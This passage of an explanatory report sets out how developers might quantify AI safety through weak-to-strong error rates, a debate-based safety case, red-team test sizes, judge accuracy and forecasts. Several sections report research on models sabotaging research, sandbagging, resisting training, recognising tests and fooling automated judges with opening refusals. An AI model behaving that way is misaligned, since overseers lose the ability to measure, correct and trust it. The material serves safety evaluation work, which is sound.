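Near the ceiling, small differences in PGR matter a great deal. With a PGR of 0.98 instead of 0.99, System B's error rate would be about 0.3%, or 1.5 times the permitted 0.2%. To get below the ceiling error rate, the student would have to outperform a copy of itself trained on correct answers. Students sometimes do this by a small margin, as one of Uzunoğlu and colleagues' student models did, but a developer can't count on it and would need a better model or a use that tolerates more errors.

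The formula also requires correct answers, because without them nobody can measure the ceiling. Burns and colleagues had them for their experiments but point out that people won't have them for tasks they cannot evaluate. A developer would therefore have to measure PGR on tasks with known answers and assume the result holds for tasks without them.

### Errors that the supervisor cannot see

That assumption is risky because weak supervision can fail on unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs corrupted in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its supervisor, so its PGR was negative. Jeon and colleagues got better results by combining several weak supervisors and letting the student learn which to rely on.

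More supervision doesn't reliably help either. With unlimited data, a student that simply fits its supervisor's answers would copy them perfectly, and its PGR would be zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds in a mathematical model that the student gains most from an intermediate number of weak answers. It also cites experiments with language models in which adding more weak answers eventually eliminated the gain.

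The remaining errors are also not a random sample. In many of the 2023 experiments, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes, though larger students copied fewer. Theoretical work cited in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) suggests that a student inherits its supervisor's errors where the two represent a problem in the same way, and that other errors tend to shrink.

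This makes the errors harder to find. If System B's remaining 2.1% were all mistakes copied from its supervisor, a check by that supervisor would pass every wrong answer and find no errors. The same could happen to people who supervise a model and then inspect a sample of its output. Burns and colleagues expect copying to be a bigger problem in future, because advanced models will probably be very good at predicting what humans would say.

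### Where a permitted error rate comes from

A developer can derive $\varepsilon$ from a limit on harm in much the same way as a required attack success rate. In an invented example, an AI system reviews 100,000 changes to a company's software each year. One wrong verdict in 2,000 leads to a serious security breach, and the company will accept 0.1 breaches per year. The permitted error rate is:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{0.1}{100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{2{,}000}} = 0.2\%$$

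If System B did this work, it would need a PGR of 0.99. If one wrong verdict in 200 led to a breach, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.02%. This is below the ceiling error rate, so no weak-to-strong method could be expected to meet it. The company could still reduce the number of changes the system reviews, or add a second check that catches different mistakes.

An average like this is useful only if the company can survive individual errors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In a low-stakes setting, a small number of decisions can do only a little damage. More exactly, $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake, where $\rho$ is the most damage one decision can do and $k$ is the number of decisions before developers retrain the system. If a bad decision does at most $1,000 of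 damage and developers retrain the system every 100 decisions, it can do at most $100,000 of damage before it is retrained.

Retraining then limits the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system. If the training signal still permits a share $\varepsilon'$ of errors, the loss over $T$ decisions grows no faster than:

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T$$

This leaves out constant factors. With 100 times as many decisions, the first part grows only tenfold, because the system learns from its mistakes. The second part grows a hundredfold, because it comes from errors that the training signal doesn't catch. In a long deployment, these uncaught errors eventually account for most of the loss.

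In a high-stakes setting, a single wrong decision can cause a disaster, so retraining may come too late. If a system made 1,000 decisions, each with an independent 0.2% chance of a catastrophic error, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 86%. The same error rate might be acceptable for a system that sorts customer complaints.

### A safety case built on an error rate

Buhl and colleagues sketch how a developer might use a bounded error rate in a safety case. They imagine a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research for its developer. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. The main danger they examine is sabotage, such as faked data or false conclusions.

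The developer trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge rewards the winner. In practice, the judge is a model that imitates human judgement. The debaters narrow their disagreement to a single point so that the judge doesn't have to check everything. Buhl and colleagues compare debate to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence of who is better even though it follows only one of the possible sequences of moves. If honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, training them to debate well should make them honest.

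The argument needs four claims, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the support for each.

| Claim | What is still missing |
|---|---|
| Training has reached a point where neither debater could do much better by playing differently | Evidence that ordinary training gets there, and that the model isn't avoiding strategies that would earn more reward |
| At that point, the system is wrong in at most a small share of cases | A debate format in which false arguments can't win, and judges without serious systematic errors |
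| Continued training keeps the error rate below $\varepsilon$ during deployment | Evidence that the developer has set up the retraining correctly and updates the model often enough |
| An error rate of $\varepsilon$ is too low to cause an unacceptable outcome | A sound estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take, including slow and subtle sabotage |

For the second claim, the best-known obstacle is an argument with a flaw that neither debater has the computing power to find. Buhl and colleagues hope that a newer debate format solves this, but it works only for questions whose answers don't change when the debaters' probability estimates shift slightly. Another obstacle is a bias that all the judges share, which would not average out over training as their random mistakes should. In the experiments Buhl and colleagues review, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had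 information that the judges lacked, but had not done so when judges and debaters had about the same information.

The fourth claim connects the error rate to harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that each run involves 1,000 actions and that sabotage takes at least 20 bad ones. At an error rate of 0.2%, the agent makes two errors per run on average, which is far too few for sabotage. But an agent that made no errors in nine runs and 20 in the tenth would have the same average, so the developer must keep the error rate low within every run. This makes the speed of retraining important. The developer must also prevent the agent from spreading sabotage over several runs, which is the purpose of resetting the datacentre.

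AI research may not be low-stakes, because a paper that wrongly concluded that the next model was safe could do enormous harm, even if each mistake in it was small. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could happen without any sabotage, because much alignment research is hard to check and both people and AI agents could miss the same systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues propose debating each final paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate helps less if the judges share a blind spot, since they could make the same mistake every time.

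Buhl and colleagues do not think a developer could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object more generally that safety cases for AI alignment usually concentrate on tests around deployment, while aerospace engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its development. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most, because its main evidence is about how the developer trains the system. However, it starts from a pre-trained model and includes little about how the developer should build one.

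### Errors made on purpose

An average error rate is much less useful for estimating risk when a model chooses its errors. In the software example, only one wrong verdict in 2,000 leads to a breach, because most mistakes happen to be harmless. A model trying to cause breaches could err only by approving dangerous changes. With enough of these to choose from, its 200 errors a year could cause 200 breaches instead of 0.1, with the same error rate and PGR. Under this assumption, the company would need an error rate of one in a million to stay within the limit.

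A model could also distort PGR by sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. Suppose a model could reach 95% accuracy but holds back to 80%, whether it trains on its weak supervisor's answers or on correct ones. If the supervisor scores 60%, the PGR is 1, because the measured ceiling is 80% instead of 95%. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* distinguishes sandbagging from many other forms of misalignment, in which the model tries to do well.

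Buhl and colleagues answer the first problem by treating every remaining error as if a skilled adversary had chosen it, then trying to show that there are too few errors to do serious damage. This is a good answer when sabotage takes many actions, but it gives no protection when one action is enough.

To lower the error rate, developers also need training to work even if the model resists it. The debate case therefore requires evidence that the model isn't avoiding strategies that would earn it more reward. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) show in *Exploration Hacking* that this concern is realistic. They fine-tuned models to underperform selectively, and these models successfully resisted reinforcement learning meant to elicit their abilities in biosecurity and AI research, while still doing well on related tasks. Current frontier models also sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding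 back when they had enough information about their training. The fine-tuned models had been trained to resist, so their success does not show that ordinary models would do the same.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports a more encouraging result. In models trained to sandbag, fine-tuning on a weak supervisor's examples broke the habit, and reinforcement learning then reliably restored full performance. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led the model to exploit flaws in the reward. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*, the sandbagging model gave plausible wrong answers up to 90% of the time, and the team restoring it had only weaker models and ten verified answers to work with. A model that could distinguish training from deployment might still perform well in training and hold back in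 deployment.

Developers also want to know whether a model is sandbagging at all. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify them. The second team classified one of the five correctly using conversations and deception probes, and two of the five after it was allowed to fine-tune the models. Calling all five honest would have been correct for three. Five models are a small sample, but a developer could not base a claim about deliberate errors on detection this poor.

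For high-stakes uses, Buhl and colleagues suggest applying debate to the system's proposed actions before it carries them out. The developer could then reject a bad proposal instead of correcting the system afterwards. They also think it plausible that human judges make fewer mistakes about severe errors than about trivial ones, so the errors that get through would mostly be minor. A developer could test this by planting errors of different severity and comparing how many of each the judges miss.

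## Testing whether the required value has been reached

Once a developer has a required value, it has to show that its system meets that value. The assistant in the invented misuse example needs an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 0.0011% per try. A system with a true ASR of 0.1%, about 90 times that limit, would still have a measured ASR of zero in 37% of tests with 1,000 tries each.

### How many clean tries are enough

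If every try succeeds with the same probability $p$, and the tries are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the number of tries at which a clean result would be surprising:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After $n$ independent tries without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about $3/n$. If the true rate were above that bound, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes.

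For the hypothetical assistant, the test requires about 270,000 attack attempts with no successes (3 divided by 0.000011). A single success would not prove that the ASR is too high, but it would raise the number of attempts needed to about 430,000. The table also gives the chance that a safe enough system would pass the test.

| Successes allowed | Tries needed | Chance of passing if the true ASR is half the limit | Chance of passing if it is a tenth of the limit |
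|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 430,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 570,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 950,000 | 57% | 99.9% |

A developer whose system only just meets the requirement will therefore usually fail the test. To pass, the developer can run a longer test or build a system much better than required.

The developer also has to choose the row in advance. Suppose it plans for 270,000 tries, sees one success, and carries on to 430,000 in the hope of seeing no more. A system exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the developer fixes the weakness behind the success, the earlier tries were on a different system, so strictly the count starts again.

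*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a less wasteful rule, under which a change invalidates only the evidence that relied on the changed part. Each piece of evidence lists the exact configuration tested, an expiry date and the components it depends on. Nobody has yet tested whether this improves decisions. The rule should work for a change such as a new payment tool, but retraining the model would probably invalidate nearly all the evidence.

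If developers tested whole campaigns instead of single tries, they would need about 2,700 campaigns without a success to support the limit of 0.11%. If each campaign took a tester two weeks, as a serious attempt might, the test would require more than a hundred years of work by one tester. Developers would have to automate most of it and then show that the automated attacker was as good as a person.

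### Tries that count for less

Repeated runs of the same test provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) examines 456 recorded runs of a phone company's customer service agent. The agent never broke a rule against making more than one tool call per message. Treating the runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.66% on the violation rate. But the runs came from only 114 tasks with four trials each, and treating each task as a single observation raises the bound to 2.6%.

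Testers could easily make the same mistake with 270,000 tries. If they made 100 tries at each of 2,700 independently chosen requests, the result could support the limit of 0.11% per campaign. If they made 1,000 tries at each of 270 requests, the total would be the same, but the bound would be 1.1%, ten times too high.

Some runs provide no evidence of whether an agent resisted an attack. *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, separates failed attacks from runs with too little evidence to judge, such as those that timed out or in which the attack never reached the agent. An agent's statement that it has leaked private data does not prove a leak either, so someone has to check whether the data reached an unauthorised recipient.

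A published attack success rate of zero can be based on very few tries. *False Floors* (2026) reports no successful attacks in four tests of defences that act on an agent's actions, each with 130, 70 or 10 tries. Even if all the tries were independent, the upper bounds on the success rate would be about 2.3%, 4.2% and 26%, respectively.

### Rates too low to test

Engineers relying on testing alone would need three billion flight-hours without a catastrophic failure to support a claim that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one such failure per billion flight-hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to log those hours.

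Two papers from 1993 set out the classic argument. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that no feasible amount of testing could establish such low failure rates. Running several versions of a program side by side would not solve the problem, because the calculation would depend on the versions failing independently, and confirming that would also take too much testing. In an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 separately written programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Layered AI safeguards have the same problem, since their layers may also fail together.

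Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if someone starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for $t$ hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another $t$ hours is only about one half:

$$\int_0^\infty t e^{-\lambda t} \cdot e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{2}$$

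The first part of the integral describes what the person now believes about the failure rate $\lambda$, and the second is the chance of surviving another $t$ hours at that rate. A test without failures therefore gives good reassurance about a period much shorter than the test, but little about a much longer one.

By this comparison, testing the invented assistant would be expensive but far from hopeless. Its 50 attackers make 5,000 tries a year in total, so 270,000 tries correspond to 54 years of attacks. A service that must avoid a disaster in any of a billion daily conversations faces the same problem as the airliner, because no test before release could approach even one day of use.

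Engineers who need very low failure rates also use other kinds of evidence. They keep critical software simple enough to analyse, prove parts of it correct mathematically, study the record of similar designs, and install a separate protection system so that no single component has to be nearly perfect. Littlewood and Strigini thought several of these methods helped, but not enough to justify the most extreme reliability claims about software. Most are also harder to apply to a neural network, because nobody can check its behaviour line by line.

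Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that going from everyday reliability to the reliability of aviation takes a "massive increase in rigour and evidence". They tried a method for safety cases on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. One step of the method is to list the simplifications in the argument that are strictly false and show that each is true enough for the decision. Any such list should include the assumption that tries are independent.

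Driverless cars are easier to assess because injury crashes are common. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, as Fortune reported that November. If comparable human drivers had four such crashes per million miles (an assumed figure), they would have had 1,080 over that distance, and Waymo's cars about 194. Chance would typically change Waymo's count by no more than about 30, so it could not explain the gap. Any remaining doubt would be about whether the comparison was fair, since Waymo did the analysis itself.

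Deaths are much harder to compare. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect average drivers to cause about three over the same distance. Even no deaths would have only just shown, at 95% confidence, that the cars were no worse than average. AI-assisted attacks with mass casualties are rarer still, and an AI assistant has no equivalent of the human driver to be compared with.

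### Tests are not a random sample of use

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use. Testers can't ensure this by sampling at random, as pollsters do from a list of voters, because there is no list of the attacks that people will attempt.

The choice of attacks can change the result more than the choice of model. In the MLCommons jailbreak tests, Maple and colleagues found that role-play and template jailbreaks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. The average for the same models would have been higher if the test had included more role-play. Real attackers would presumably switch to whatever works, so an average over all methods probably understates their success rate.

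Attackers also learn from a system's responses. *False Floors* cites experiments by Ma and colleagues in which an adaptive attack succeeded far more often than fixed attacks against nearly every defence tested. If a developer's 270,000 tries all used known jailbreaks, a clean result would show that the system resists those jailbreaks, but the bound would not cover new ones.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the type of harm named in human testers' instructions affected what they elicited about as much as the choice of model did. Finding few harms may therefore reflect the instructions as well as the system, and red-teaming can't rule out harms that nobody asked the testers to look for. The paper recommends that developers disclose the instructions at least to regulators and reviewers, even when publishing them would be dangerous.

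A different problem arises if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. The stronger models that have since replaced it may well do better.

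A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and a developer would have to rule that out. If a model recognised 90% of the tests and refused perfectly in those, only 27,000 of 270,000 clean tries would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour. The upper bound would then be 0.011%, ten times the limit. If it recognised all of them, no number of tries would provide a bound. More realistic tests help, as does checking whether the model behaves the same way in real conversations. A separate filter that reads every message is less of a concern, provided it works the same way in tests and real conversations.

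### When the judge is wrong

An automated judge decides which tries succeeded, because 270,000 answers are too many to read by hand. In June 2026, researchers compared such judges with people's majority votes on 596 answers from the validation set of HarmBench, the jailbreak benchmark. A classifier trained for the task identified 97.4% of the harmful answers (its recall), while three general chat models acting as judges identified between 6% and 65%.

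A judge that misses successes makes a system look safer and makes a test with no detected successes less informative. The table applies these recalls to the invented requirement, leaving out false alarms.

| Judge | Recall | Reported ASR if the true ASR is 10% | Clean tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 10% | 270,000 |
| Trained classifier | 0.974 | 9.7% | 277,000 |
| Best chat model | 0.65 | 6.5% | 415,000 |
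| Worst chat model | 0.06 | 0.6% | 4.5 million |

Judges also raise false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful, and it was 0.835 for the classifier and 0.81 to 0.94 for the chat models. A developer can correct for both errors:

$$\text{true ASR} = \text{reported ASR} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

If the judge's precision is 0.9, a reported ASR of 5% means a true ASR of about 7% at a recall of 0.65, and 75% at a recall of 0.06. Correcting the reported ASR this way works only if the developer measured precision and recall on answers like those in its own test. Precision falls as harmful answers become rarer. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, a perfectly safe system would get about 2,700 flags in 270,000 tries. People could check those flags by hand, but the harmful answers the judge missed are a greater danger because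 nobody would check them.

The researchers also tried to change the judges' verdicts without changing the harmful text. Adding harmless-looking framing reversed the chat models' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time, and a single sentence of refusal at the start was often enough. The classifier resisted these additions, but an attack that used its internal parameters reversed 21 of 30 correct verdicts. A model that begins by refusing and then helps anyway could therefore get a good score without anyone intending to cheat.

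A judge sometimes gives no verdict. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of layered safeguards, the main judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. A second judge rated 167 of the 240 as successful attacks, so counting the refusals as failed attacks would have understated the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points. When the limit is one success in 90,000 tries, even a few ungraded responses could change the conclusion. A judge may also be most likely to refuse when the response is most dangerous.

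Competent judges can disagree about what counts as a success. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) had two judges score the same 14,560 runs of an AI agent under attack. They found similar rates of complete success, 5.6% and 5.3%, but the first judge found partial success in 2.0% of runs and the second in 7.3%. The share of runs with any success was therefore 7.6% or 12.6%, depending on the judge. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that changing how answers were scored affected the results more than changing the prompts.

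The threat model should determine which responses count as successful attacks. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a human annotator labelled 1,040 responses using a rule that depended on severity. For requests about weapons or malware, a response counted as a success if the model agreed and gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not fully work. For requests such as fake news or insults, the content had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes did not count. When one model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then gave a recipe for sauce, the annotator labelled the response a failure, whereas a judge that checked only for agreement would have labelled it a success.

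### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A developer that can't run hundreds of thousands of tests may be able to extrapolate from fewer. A jailbreak request that fails once might succeed once in 1,000 repetitions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this chance, which it calls the request's elicitation probability, to show how close a failed request came to working.

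Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. The highest scores should rise almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests sampled. The team fits a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extends it to the number of requests expected in real use.

In an invented example, the developer tests 1,000 requests and measures the first two rows. The line then predicts the others.

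| Rarity of the request | Chance that it works on one try | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

If the developer had tried each request only once, they would probably have seen no successes. But a deployment with 100,000 such requests would be expected to include one that succeeds about once in 50 tries.

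Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using up to 100,000 machine-written requests for each. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast how effective the most effective of 90,000 would be, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a developer too confident.

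To save computing power, most of the experiments measured the chance of a specific sentence or keyword, not of useful instructions in general. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the best request would work more than half the time.

The method assumes that future requests come from the same source as the test requests, and that attackers do not adapt. It is therefore better suited to accidents in ordinary use, or to many unskilled attackers, than to a determined expert. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) later used 30% of a set of 7,725 requests to predict the worst results among the rest, with good accuracy. But that set was 309 requests in 25 wordings each, a much narrower range than real users would produce.

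A forecast that is off by a factor of ten is still accurate enough for deciding where to look for problems. But to show that the invented assistant meets its limit, the developer would want a forecast well under a tenth of that limit. Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecasts with real requests after release, which would make them less dependent on an artificial sample and might give warning before the first serious failure.

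### Evidence about the whole system

Wu, Zhang and Yu argued in September 2026 that one successful jailbreak proves a system can still do harm, while a run of failed attempts covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Showing that the system can no longer do that harm therefore requires evidence about the whole system.

In Huang's phone company example, one rule forbade the agent from restoring a line whose contract had ended. The rule applied in 32 runs and the agent broke it in 30, but the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes because it checked only the outcome. Huang then simulated a gate, a simple program that checks the contract record before the agent can restore a line, and found that it would have blocked all 30 attempts.

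A gate like this gives a guarantee that no number of clean runs could, as long as every restoration passes through it and the record is correct. But it can only stop actions, so it could not make the agent run a diagnostic after each repair. No simple rule can recognise every dangerous answer to a question about biology. The invented assistant gives advice instead of taking actions, so gates would help mainly in secondary ways, such as limiting how many tries one account can make.

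Testing the whole system also shows which part provides the protection. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested biology assistants that combined a commercial model with an added safeguard. Two of them, built on Claude Opus, distinguished well between hazardous and harmless requests. The provider's own service accounted for 55.3 percentage points of this, while the added safeguards contributed −4.3 and 0.0. A developer that credited its own safeguard and then switched providers could have lost nearly all its protection.

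### Choosing a safety margin

A safety margin is the distance between the required value and the value the developer accepts. The 95% bound allows for chance variation in the test results, but not for errors in the threat model that produced the required value. In Anthropic's bioweapons trial, the gap between the result and the limit was smaller than the result's stated error, which left hardly any margin even for chance.

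One way to choose the margin is to start from the uncertainty in each input. In the invented example, suppose that three inputs (the number of attackers, their tries per campaign, and how well the tests represent real attacks) each have a 95% chance of being within a factor of ten of the estimate. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the combined factor is:

$$10^{\sqrt{3}} \approx 54$$

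If the errors all went the same way, the factor could be 1,000. The developer then has to decide what the margin should achieve.

| Aim | Margin | Accepted ASR | Clean tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within the limit if the best estimates are right | 1 | 0.0011% | 270,000 |
| Keep the average risk, over all plausible inputs, at the limit | 8 | 0.00014% | 2.1 million |
| Be 97.5% sure that the risk is within the limit | 54 | 0.00002% | 15 million |

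The second row assumes that the errors follow a log-normal distribution. The average risk is then eight times the middle estimate, because underestimating an input tenfold adds more risk than overestimating it tenfold removes. A developer that used its best estimates without a margin would therefore exceed its limit on average, even if those estimates were unbiased. The second row seems a reasonable minimum for harms society can recover from, and the third is more appropriate for irreversible harms.

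If a margin of 54 makes the test unaffordable, reducing the uncertainty may be cheaper than testing for longer. If the developer reliably closed accounts after 100 tries and could prevent attackers from opening new ones, it would no longer have to guess the number of tries per campaign. The margin would then fall to 26, the combined factor for the other two inputs, which would cut the test for the third row by about half.

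### When the metric becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A safety metric is useful because it usually changes with the risk. Once developers optimise the metric, they may find ways to improve it without changing the risk.

This can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true ASR of 1%, and tests them all on the same 300 attacks. There is a 63% chance that at least one version will resist every attack. If the developer releases that version and applies the rule of three, it will report an upper bound of 1% as though it had run a single test, even though it selected the best of 20 results.

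Training on the test does more damage, because the model can learn to resist the particular attacks in the test rather than attacks in general. Training against an automated judge could likewise teach the model to open with a refusal and then help. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) identified 57 ways in which benchmarks can mislead their users. One is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, a failure they judged would be 70% less likely if access were restricted. MLCommons, for example, restricts access to its AILuminate safety benchmark, while anyone can run the older reasoning test WinoGrande without limit.

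Keeping a test secret prevents outside researchers from checking its questions for mistakes. McGregor and colleagues accept that open benchmarks are often better for research and want restrictions mainly on those that inform real decisions. A developer could likewise use open tests during development and give an independent evaluator a separate set for the release decision. If the system failed and the developer used the results to improve it, the evaluator would need new attacks for the next test, which for the invented assistant would mean another 270,000 tries.

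## Forecasting when a technique will be good enough

A developer whose safeguards fail the test will want to know how long it must wait for better ones. If the metric has improved steadily, the developer can fit a curve to past results and extend it. But the developer can only read a date off the curve once somebody has set the value the metric must reach.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant's attack success rate (ASR) is 2% today and halves every year. The number of years until it reaches a target $r$ is:

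$$t = \log_2\frac{2\%}{r}$$

The table applies this to three targets, including the strictest, the 0.0011% required in the invented misuse example. It also gives the dates if the ASR halves somewhat faster or slower than the developer believes.

| Target ASR | Halving every 10 months | Halving every 12 months | Halving every 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 2.5 years |
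| 0.01% | 6.4 years | 7.6 years | 9.6 years |
| 0.0011% | 9.0 years | 10.8 years | 13.5 years |

Uncertainty about the trend moves the date for the strictest target by four and a half years, while switching from the loosest target to the strictest moves it by nearly nine. Two forecasters who agree on every past measurement could therefore differ by nearly nine years if one thinks 0.5% is good enough and the other holds to the strictest target.

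A rough target is much better than none. If the ASR halves every year, a tenfold error in the required value moves the forecast date by only 3.3 years. A developer that knows its target to within a factor of ten can therefore tell whether a technique is two years or ten years from being good enough.

### When the required value moves

The required value tightens as a system meets more attacks. Let $d$ be the yearly rate at which the ASR falls and $g$ the yearly rate at which the required ASR falls, both as continuous rates. The time until the two meet is:

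$$t = \frac{\ln(\text{current ASR}/\text{required ASR})}{d-g}$$

Halving every year means that $d$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If exposure grows by 50% a year, $g$ is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41, and the 10.8 years become:

$$t = \frac{\ln(2\%/0.0011\%)}{\ln 2-\ln 1.5} \approx 26 \text{ years}$$

If exposure doubles every year, $d-g$ is zero and the safeguards never become good enough. They would get twice as good each year, but the ASR would stay about 1,800 times too high.

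The 26-year figure is unrealistic because it assumes that the example's 50 attackers a year grow to nearly two million, which would lower the required ASR to one success in about 3.6 billion tries. Growth like that has to stop at some point. If it stopped after five years, the ASR would meet the requirement in just under 14 years. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both how fast the required ASR will fall and how long it will keep falling.

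AI could change both rates, since AI agents already do some safety research. If AI doubled both $d$ and $g$, the 26 years would shrink to 13. If it doubled only $g$, the required value would fall faster than the ASR, and the gap would widen every year. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, worries about something like the second case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He wants developers to slow down, which would lower $g$, so that risk prevention can keep up.

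### What moves the target in practice

Growth in ordinary use matters most for accidents. A service with twice as many conversations has roughly twice as many chances to give someone dangerous medical advice. Serious misuse may grow more slowly than the user base, because it depends on how many people want to do harm and think AI would help them.

More capable models tighten the requirement even if the number of attackers doesn't grow. The UK AI Security Institute found in its trends report that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus if they used a frontier model instead of the internet alone. It also found that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. In the misuse example, a model that raised an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 20% would make the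 required ASR eleven times stricter and delay the date by about three and a half years. A single release could cause such a change, so a smooth growth rate may describe it poorly.

Models with downloadable weights complicate forecasting further. The institute reported in late 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by four to eight months, a gap that had narrowed over two years. If a developer measures the risk it adds against whatever attackers can already download, its requirement loosens as those models catch up, and its safeguards would count as good enough sooner because the world had become more dangerous. The invented example avoids this by measuring added risk against a world without any of the developers' systems.

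Attackers' tools improve too. Anthropic built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with people who had taken part in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the system matched or beat the best human submission on all 24 combinations of a question and a safeguard. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. If attackers had similar tools and made 1,000 tries per campaign instead of 100, the required ASR would be ten times lower, which would add 3.3 years to the forecast. Better attacks could also raise the measured ASR and break the trend. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic promises to keep its protections rigorous but adds that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

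Better defences across society bring the date forward. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. If better defences halved attackers' chance of success, both with and without AI, the required ASR would double and the date would come a year sooner. But the number of flaws found doesn't show how many attacks will now fail, so it can't be used directly in the formula.

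Finally, developers can redefine the target. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists two thresholds redefined since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. A forecast based on the old definitions would need recalculating even if no model had changed.

### Time horizons as a deadline

METR tracks AI capability rather than safety, so its measure could give safeguard developers a deadline. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long successful attempts take. For each AI agent, METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of completing a task from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which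 the agent would succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent can work by itself.

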